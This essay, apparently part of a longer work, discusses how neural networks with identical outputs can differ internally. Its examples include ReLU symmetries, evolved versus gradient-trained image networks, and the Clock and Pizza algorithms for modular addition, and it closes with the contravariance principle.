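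A single animal can also change from one circuit to another as it grows. *Extrasynaptic signaling enables an asymmetric juvenile motor circuit to produce symmetric undulation* describes a worm that bends its body evenly up and down as both a juvenile and an adult. In the juvenile, motor neurons drive only the upward bends. Other neurons steadily excite the lower muscles with chemicals released outside synapses, and the downward bends occur between the upward ones. The adult has a separate circuit for each direction. The worm moves in much the same way throughout the change. This is degeneracy in a healthy animal, without the injury that complicates the evidence from human patients.

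## Networks with identical outputs and different internal structure

Experimenters can observe a crab or a sea slug only under a limited range of conditions, so they can't know whether two animals would respond alike under all conditions. For some artificial networks, we can prove algebraically that two networks give the same output for every possible input, and then ask how much their internal structure can differ.

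### One sum, two networks

The simplest case is a linear network, whose units output their weighted totals without applying the function f. Suppose it has two layers. W₁ is the matrix, or table, of weights from the inputs to the hidden units (those between input and output), and W₂ is the matrix of weights from the hidden units to the output. For a list of inputs x, the output is

y = W₂W₁x

Let A be any invertible matrix of the right size, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output is now

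(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁x = W₂W₁x

Every choice of A therefore gives a network with the same input-output function.

A network can add two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with different sets of weights. In the first version, each hidden unit copies one input and the output unit adds them, so W₁ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W₂ is (1, 1). The second version uses a matrix A with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse A⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Its first layer is AW₁, which equals A, and its second layer is W₂A⁻¹, which equals (0, 1).

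| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | x₁ | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| Hidden unit 2 | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Output | unit 1 + unit 2 | unit 2 |
| Output after ablating unit 1 | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Output after ablating unit 2 | x₁ | 0 |

Given 3 and 5, both networks output 8, but the hidden units hold 3 and 5 in the first network and 11 and 8 in the second. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that each unit in the first network handles one input, and that only unit 2 affects the output in the second. Both conclusions are correct, but neither applies to the other network. Recordings could mislead too. In the second network, unit 1 minus unit 2 equals x₁, so a researcher could recover both inputs from the hidden layer even though the output never uses them separately.

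The difference remains when both hidden units contribute to the output. If A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the output is a third of the sum of the two hidden units. Ablating unit 1 then leaves (x₁ + 2x₂)/3, a mixture of both inputs.

We could object that these networks have one structure written in different coordinates. Anyone who knows A can translate an experiment on the first network into one on the second. For example, setting both hidden units of the second network to twice the value of unit 2 minus the value of unit 1 makes the output x₂, just as ablating unit 1 does in the first. So the difference matters to a researcher who studies single units, but matters little to one who studies directions in activation space and knows how the two sets of directions correspond.

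### Which freedoms survive in nonlinear networks

Most networks do apply a function f at each hidden unit. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f replaces negative totals with zero. Mixing units with an arbitrary matrix no longer works, because with ReLU, f(3) + f(−2) is 3 while f(3 − 2) is 1.

Two kinds of change to a ReLU network always leave its output the same. We can reorder the hidden units in a layer, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because ReLU(2z)/2 = ReLU(z). The number must be positive because ReLU(3) is 3 but ReLU(−3) is 0, not −3. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! possible orders (3,628,800 for ten units) and d independent scaling factors for a layer of d units.

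Two such networks can have weights that look very different, but the difference is a trivial relabelling. Each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, and ablating either one has the same effect. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only in these two ways as equivalent, and examines whether the input-output function determines everything else.

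It doesn't always, because different units can build the same curve. Suppose the output should be 0 for inputs below 0, rise steadily to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. Either of these formulas works for every x:

f(x) − f(x − 1)

1 + f(−x) − f(1 − x)

| Input | Output of both | Hidden units, first formula | Hidden units, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
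| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

At an input of 2, ablating the first unit changes the first network's output from 1 to −1. Both units in the second network output zero at that input, so ablating either one leaves the network's output unchanged. No reordering or rescaling can match the units of one network to those of the other.

This example works only if the slopes cancel exactly, which almost never happens with random weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a proof that, outside degenerate cases, reordering units and positive rescaling are the only ways to change the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer without changing its output. Under known conditions, networks that use the S-shaped function tanh allow only reordering and flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

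Deeper ReLU networks are harder to analyse. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that allow further changes to the weights without changing the network's output. It also proves that many architectures have a sizeable set of weights for which no such further changes exist. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody has a general description of which weights produce the same function when a network has more than one hidden layer.

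Spare units also let networks with different weights produce the same outputs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Sussmann with showing in 1992 that a network's weights may not be unique if the network is larger than its function requires. A spare unit can compute anything without affecting the output if its outgoing weight is zero, as it is for unit 1 in the second adding network. Modern networks usually have far more units than they need, so this freedom probably matters in practice.

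### What noise and small weights select

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the solutions that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. They then asked which of these solutions have hidden layers that reflect the task. To test this, they checked whether the similarity between any two inputs in the hidden layer depends only on the training data or also on the particular weights.

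Without further constraints, a network can produce the same output with almost any arrangement of hidden activity. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant, and the output was still correct.

A preference for small weights removes most of this freedom. In the adding example, the squares of all the weights total 4 in the first network and 8 in the second. The smallest total that gives the correct output is 2√2, or about 2.8. At this minimum, every active hidden unit holds a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so the hidden layer no longer carries the two inputs separately. In one such network, each hidden unit holds 0.595(x₁ + x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 0.841. In another, unit 1 holds 0.841(x₁ + x₂) and has an outgoing weight of 1.189, while unit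 2 is idle.

All the smallest-weight networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer. Their single units can still differ, and ablating unit 1 can remove the whole output, half of it or none of it. Braun and colleagues describe the hidden layer as fixed by small weights up to rotations and reflections. A preference for small weights can therefore give two networks matching patterns of activity without matching units.

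Noise in the inputs doesn't have the same effect, because the extra error it causes depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is identical in all the adding networks. Accuracy on new data also depends only on this product, so it can't be used to distinguish the networks either.

Noise in the weights does favor some of these networks over others, because it causes larger errors when hidden activity or outgoing weights are large. When the inputs are 3 and 5, the idle unit in the second adding network has an activity of 11. If noise changes its outgoing weight from 0 to 0.1, the output rises from 8 to 9.1. In the smallest-weight network whose hidden units contribute equally, the same change to one outgoing weight adds only about 0.5. Braun and colleagues prove that, if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, only solutions whose hidden similarities are determined by the data perform best.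 When the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, these are exactly the smallest-weight solutions.

They also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Starting from a trained network, they altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Matching labels is a weaker condition than matching outputs, since a network can become less confident without changing its label. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the input-output function exactly, such as adding idle units or splitting one unit into two copies. The altered networks were more sensitive to noise in their weights. Rescaling, which ablation can't detect, had the same effect.

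Braun and colleagues' results establish multiple realizability more than multiple realization. The elephants exist because researchers searched for them, and the proofs describe the available solutions but don't show which ones training finds. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may favour solutions with small weights. Testing whether realistic searches produce different internal structures requires networks that nobody designed to differ.

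### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel of a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's output for every input on that grid. Researchers can also map each hidden unit by colouring every pixel according to the unit's activation there.

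One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made new versions of the networks that generated them by altering weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Nobody set a final target, and one lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

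Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in conventional layers without changing its computation. They trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two images look the same, though the match is very close rather than exact. The researchers repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple.

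The two skull networks have very different internal structures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. A single unit can create this symmetry by applying a bell-shaped function to horizontal position, because the function has the same value at 0.3 and −0.3. Later units that build on that unit's output can also be symmetric. The trained network's maps are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face match only at the final output, after 12 layers.

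Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while leaving a recognizable skull. Changing the trained network's weights distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple network, weights that changed the apple's size also altered the stem. The published pictures were chosen to show each network at its best, but the researchers released the full set.

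They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate machinery for things that follow one rule, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets this as a gap between observation and intervention, since two networks with identical outputs can respond differently when we change something inside them.

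The trained skull is unlikely to be a simple rotation of the evolved one, with the same organization spread across different units. Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull's hidden activity along the directions in which it varied most, and it looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which should not favour any rotation of the coordinates. The evolved skull still changed coherently and the trained one still broke up. This test doesn't cover every change that also stretches the coordinates, as the matrix A does in the adding example. Networks made only of ReLUs also had disorderly maps, so the evolved design's unusual mixture of functions isn't the cause of the disorder.

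The two skull networks are a much better candidate for multiple realization than two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Both skull networks perform the same task on the grid, but one reuses a computation for both sides of the face and the other apparently doesn't.

### What happens when the networks learn something new

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether this difference affects later learning. One task was to compute |x|, which drops the minus sign from a negative number. They built a ReLU network by hand that computes f(x) + f(−x) and passes the sum through its later layers, so one later weight can change the slope on both sides of zero. They trained other networks of the same size on examples of |x|.

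They then retrained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and bringing it back up. After 20 rounds, they tested the networks on negative inputs. The hand-built network had kept its original function there much better than the trained ones.

The evolved pictures gave the same result. Lehman and Stanley retrained the skull networks on part of the image while the mouth gradually opened and closed. After 30 rounds, the evolved network still drew the rest of the skull well, but the trained network's drawing had visibly degraded. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more, even though the enlarged networks initially drew the same picture.

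The advantage depends on what the networks have to learn. It disappeared when the new target for |x| was a saw-tooth wave, or when the new skull had an X painted on one side. Conventionally trained networks forgot much less when the change was a uniform rescaling of the output, which any network can make by rescaling its last layer of weights. So the evolved and hand-built networks are better prepared for particular changes, but this doesn't show that their representations are better in general.

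The networks produce the same outputs while their weights stay fixed but differ when trained on something new, just as two *Tritonia* can swim alike until they are injured.

### Why the skulls differ

The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show that gradient descent causes the difference. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a target matters more than the method of adjusting weights. The order in which features appear may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, so later versions could build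 on it.

The way Picbreeder visitors selected pictures probably matters too. They chose among altered versions of a picture, so a network would tend to leave few descendants if small changes to it usually made the picture incoherent. Changing one weight and redrawing the picture tests much the same thing, whether the picture stays coherent after a small change. The trained network was rewarded only for matching 65,536 colours, not for how its picture varied. This possible effect of selection resembles Braun and colleagues' finding that disturbances to the weights favour orderly hidden layers, although their proof covers only linear networks and a different kind of disturbance.

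Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an independent group, call the evidence limited in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* because the skull, butterfly and apple are all artificial products of human selection. When they kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomized most of its weights and trained it by gradient descent, some of its hidden units became symmetric. They also trained a larger network while repeatedly removing units that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its maps more regular. Three standard methods of removing weights didn't produce this effect, and their method worked best at a particular number of layers for each picture.

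Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. This is a rough measure of organization, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test. Even so, their results count against the idea that gradient descent can produce only fractured networks.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The co-authors include Stanley and Lehman, who helped propose the original hypothesis. The team trained a second network to compress the first one's hidden activity, and penalized the first network for activity that was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular maps than an ordinary one and drew nearly the same picture. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that human-guided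 search may therefore be unnecessary.

### From one picture to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 9 in all three trials when asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It answered 10 in all three when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and animals, which would mean that one network contained more than one realizer of addition.

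This evidence is weak. The skull networks are interesting because their outputs match, but GPT-3's answers show only that its performance was uneven. A single adding procedure could also fail on animals if an earlier step gave it the wrong numbers. The later GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it could still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network is. If so, researchers would have to examine the mechanism, because neither right nor wrong answers to these questions can show whether a model is fractured.

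There are also reasons to doubt that the skull result will carry over. The network trained on only one picture, and a rule that saves effort across thousands of faces may save little on one. Language models train on far more varied data, and transformers reuse the same weights at every position in a text. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different design might unify a network's representations. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to use one mechanism for both sides of the face, but leave that experiment to future work.

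## Small networks trained on modular addition

The skull networks came from an unusual breeding process, so they don't show how much ordinarily trained networks differ from one another. Researchers have studied that question closely in networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number n called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 3 because the count starts again after 12.

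Modular addition suits this question because every input has a known answer and can be tested. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher can check whether two networks agree on all of them. The networks are also small enough to reverse-engineer, often with a single hidden layer of a few hundred units. Each network computes a score for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is taken as its response. Two networks can therefore agree on every answer and still produce different scores.

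### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that added numbers from 0 to 112 with a modulus of 113. They reported that it turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. For a number a, it represents cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

w = 2πk/113

and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

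cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the wrong answers next to the right one on the circle would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. This network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where it is next to the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35, where it is almost opposite. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

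Nanda and colleagues tested their account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They then replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

The network memorized its training sums before it learned this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible sums, and it learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But the trigonometric circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400, while the answers to the training sums stayed correct. Nanda and colleagues think a penalty on large weights drove the change, because the calculation needs smaller weights than memorization does.

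One network thus performed the same function on the training sums first from memory and later by calculation. This is a clear case of multiple realization over time, clearer than most comparisons between finished networks, because memorized answers don't help with new sums.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and reported a second one, the Pizza. Both start by placing the two input numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which involves multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

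We can work through 8 + 7 on the 12-hour face, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, so its cosine and sine are (−0.5, −0.866). The number 7 is at 210 degrees, which gives (−0.866, −0.5). The Clock multiplies these values:

cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sine of the sum = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is the position of 3.

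The Pizza algorithm averages the two points to get (−0.683, −0.683), which is at 225 degrees, halfway between the inputs, and 0.966 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, so the answer is again 3. Other pairs with the same answer may have averages on the opposite side of the circle. The average of 1 and 2, for example, is at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 90. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and the area around that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

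A network can double the angle of a point (x, y), at least approximately, using only sums and absolute values:

new x = |x| − |y|

new y = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For (−0.683, −0.683) this gives (0, 0.966), at 90 degrees. ReLU units are well suited to this because |x| = f(x) + f(−x). Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated version. According to the later paper *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), their only confirmation that the hidden layer doubles the angle came from trying every input. That paper explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

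The two algorithms give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the distance from the centre of the circle to the average of the two inputs, which shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle.

| Sum | Angle between the inputs | Clock's score for 3 | Pizza's score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
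| 8 + 7 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 | 90° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 5 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of the sums right.

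### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, giving every token equal weight regardless of the input. They classified the networks using two measurements.

The first, distance irrelevance, is how much a network's scores for correct answers vary among input pairs that are the same distance apart, divided by how much those scores vary overall. A low ratio means that the distance between the inputs explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

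The second, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a small change in the network's representation of each input. The Pizza first adds the inputs together, so the two responses should match. In the Clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% with constant attention and 33.4% with standard attention.

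Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that blended the two designs, using an attention rate that ran from 0 for constant attention to 1 for standard attention. As the rate rose, the networks changed from the Pizza to the Clock over a fairly narrow range. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. The researchers' explanation is that attention can multiply its inputs, whereas the other layers can only add them and apply a simple function. Widening a network strengthens those other layers more than it does attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

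Most of the networks didn't fit this scheme. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Clock and Pizza were therefore the main algorithms among the circular networks, but they weren't the only ways to do the task.

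### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of moves where any two combine to make another and each has a move that undoes it. The turns of a clock hand form one group. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another, in which the order of the moves matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. The network turns each move into a matrix, written ρ(a) for move a, and multiplies the two matrices together. It then scores each possible answer c by

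tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the move that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is right, because c⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of the first two moves. On a clock the matrices are rotations. Multiplying them gives the trigonometric identities above, and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

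A group usually has several representations, which are ways to turn its moves into matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this family of algorithms. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different representations, or a different number of them. Chughtai and colleagues were testing universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. They saw their results as evidence for a weak version, in which networks share general principles, and against a strong version, in which networks also share specific circuits.

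In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup for shuffles of five and six cards but reached a very different conclusion. They found that the hidden units sort shuffles into sets called cosets. On a clock, for example, grouping the hours by their remainder when divided by 3 gives three cosets: {1, 4, 7, 10}, {2, 5, 8, 11} and {3, 6, 9, 12}. For five cards, one coset contains every shuffle that moves the fifth card to first place.

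In one example, a hidden unit tests whether two shuffles in a row move the fifth card to the front. This happens only if the first shuffle puts that card in the place from which the second takes its front card. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the unit's total if it puts the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if it takes the front card from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The total is zero exactly when the two places match. Because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect negative totals. With 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting and finishing places, the network can identify any shuffle of five cards.

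The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same scores. Suppose a network scores each answer by how many of the five cards that answer puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3. In the representation that networks most often use alongside a simple one that distinguishes odd from even shuffles, the traces for these answers are 4 and 2. The trace is always one less than the count, so a network that only checks where cards end up can produce the scores that the matrix account predicts.

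Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices for the combined move from the hidden units. This doesn't settle whether the network multiplied matrices, because one could work out the same matrices from a complete record of where each card went.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts. It concluded that both correctly describe the weights of individual units, but that neither describes precisely how the units combine. It also tested its own explanation by a stricter existing standard, which is whether an explanation helps to prove how accurate a network is with less computation than checking every case. On 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, a check based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for checking every case. But this explanation was also incomplete, because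 it didn't hold for some of the networks.

### A common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks share one algorithm if we describe it abstractly enough. They based this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one sum with several smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 7 on a clock from two remainders. The ordinary sum, 15, leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so the answer must be 3, 6, 9 or 12. It leaves 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11, and the only number on both lists is 3.

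This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version instead. A hidden unit with a given frequency responds to a band of neighboring answers on the circle for that frequency, which they call an approximate coset. Units with other frequencies respond to different bands, and the bands overlap at the right answer. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same method.

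The account makes predictions that researchers can test. One is that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least p, the right answer will be more than δm ahead of every other answer if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

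For a modulus of n = 59, with p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs only seven. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

They also trained networks with a modulus of 66, which does have smaller factors. All the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as we would expect if networks approximate the Chinese remainder method. The evidence is mixed, though, because networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't produce exact cosets.

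Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers don't fit well. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and say these networks may learn something different that everyone has missed.

### Whether trained networks use the Clock

That paper still treated the Clock and the Pizza as different ways of carrying out the plan. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, goes further and argues that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks.

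They start from a formula for the total that reaches a hidden unit before it applies ReLU:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed angles that differ from unit to unit. If they are equal within each unit, the total is

(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ₁ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ₁

Only the two sums in brackets depend on the inputs, and they are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. All the units at that frequency therefore carry a point on the Pizza's disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the units carry the positions of a and b separately, and together these positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In neither case do the units receive the sum of the two angles, which the Clock uses.

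Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group of units with the same frequency, and the activity formed a disc. The researchers then trained hundreds more networks and compared where their hidden units were most active. By their measure, networks with constant attention and networks with standard attention were at least five times closer to each other than either group was to networks that take the two inputs side by side, which produced a torus.

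This is good evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it, in which attention adds the angles before the hidden layer, but weaker evidence against the original account. Nanda and colleagues said that attention and the hidden layer carry out the trigonometric identities together, and they fitted their formulas to the hidden units after ReLU. Applying a curved function to a sum can produce a product, since (x + y)² contains 2xy. So a network could have a disc before ReLU and a representation of the added angle after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities. That is a fair summary as long as we don't take it to specify where the multiplication happens.

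Some evidence also suggests that the two designs aren't quite the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some hidden units in standard-attention networks receive a second term that depends on the product of the two inputs, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. Gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the designs on average, although individual networks overlapped. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Clock network to one circle, its accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the inputs. This is hard to explain if the network uses a pure disc, because every pair of nearly opposite inputs would land close to the centre.

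### How many algorithms there are

The number of algorithms these networks use depends on how abstractly we describe the algorithms. Bechtel and Mundale raised this same grain problem about brains.

| What the description specifies | Which networks count as the same |
|---|---|
| Positions of two numbers on circles determine the position of their sum | every accurate network with circular representations |
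| Bands of possible answers overlap at the right one | Clock, Pizza and side-by-side networks |
| The first hidden layer receives a disc or a torus | Clock and Pizza together, side-by-side networks apart |
| Scores do or do not depend on the distance between inputs | Clock and Pizza apart, with some in between |
| The particular frequencies | few separately trained networks |

The first description is too coarse to identify an algorithm, because the map from a torus to a circle is modular addition itself, expressed geometrically. Any network with circular representations has to compute that map to get the right answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all their networks approximate it and count this in favour of universality, but it shows only that the networks perform the same task. The more informative finding is that some networks first map the torus to a disc, while others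 keep the torus.

The last description is too fine-grained. With a modulus of 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. But when the modulus is prime, as 113 is, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any one frequency into any other, so changing the frequency does little more than relabel the numbers. Such a change is more like the different settings of the crabs' circuits than a new mechanism.

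The three intermediate descriptions are all falsifiable, as are the four rules shared by the electric fish. Experiments show that different descriptions are useful for different purposes. The approximate Chinese remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which the difference between Clock and Pizza doesn't. But it doesn't predict that a Pizza network restricted to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a Clock network won't. Predicting how damage will affect a network requires the finer description.

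For the same reason, the side-by-side networks are a better candidate for multiple realization than the Clock and Pizza pair. A disc loses information about opposite numbers that a torus keeps, so the later steps have to work with different information. Whether Clock networks also differ importantly from Pizza networks depends on how much the multiplied term contributes. Researchers could test this by removing that term from a Clock network restricted to one circle and checking whether it starts to fail on nearly opposite numbers.

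## Whether harder tasks push networks toward the same solution

Networks trained on modular addition learned several ways to do it, but modular addition is easy for a network with hundreds of units. A harder task might have fewer solutions. Rosa Cao, who argued that complex functions have few possible realizers, and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this idea the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They propose that the harder a task is, the smaller and less varied the set of systems that can do it. If they are right, a monkey's visual system and a network trained to recognize objects may be alike inside simply because both can do something difficult.

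### Why a hard task might have few solutions

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. For example, adding any two whole numbers below 100,000 is harder than adding any two below 100. So no more systems can do A than can do B, a principle Cao and Yamins call a tautology.

The extra demands matter most when resources are limited. A stored table of answers needs 10,000 entries for the easier sums and 10 billion for the harder ones, so a machine with a small memory would have to calculate the harder answers. Cao and Yamins suggest that the approach works best with networks just large enough for the task.

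However, the tautology only limits how many systems can do a task, not how alike they are. Suppose there are two ways to add and three ways to sort a list. Doing both is harder than only adding, so fewer machines can do both. Yet there are six ways to do both and only two ways to add. So we have to find out by experiment whether harder tasks make solutions more alike.

Cao and Yamins's main example is vision. Far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background than can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Networks trained to classify photographs also predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to new images, and do so better than untrained networks or earlier models.

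The argument can fail if the test is easier than the task it stands for. If every boat in a set of photographs is on water and nothing else is, a network can pass by detecting water. Similarly, Cao and Yamins note that networks trained on images that vary too little can generalize poorly and develop features unlike those in the brain. They advise neuroscientists to start with realistic, difficult tasks instead of the simplest version available.

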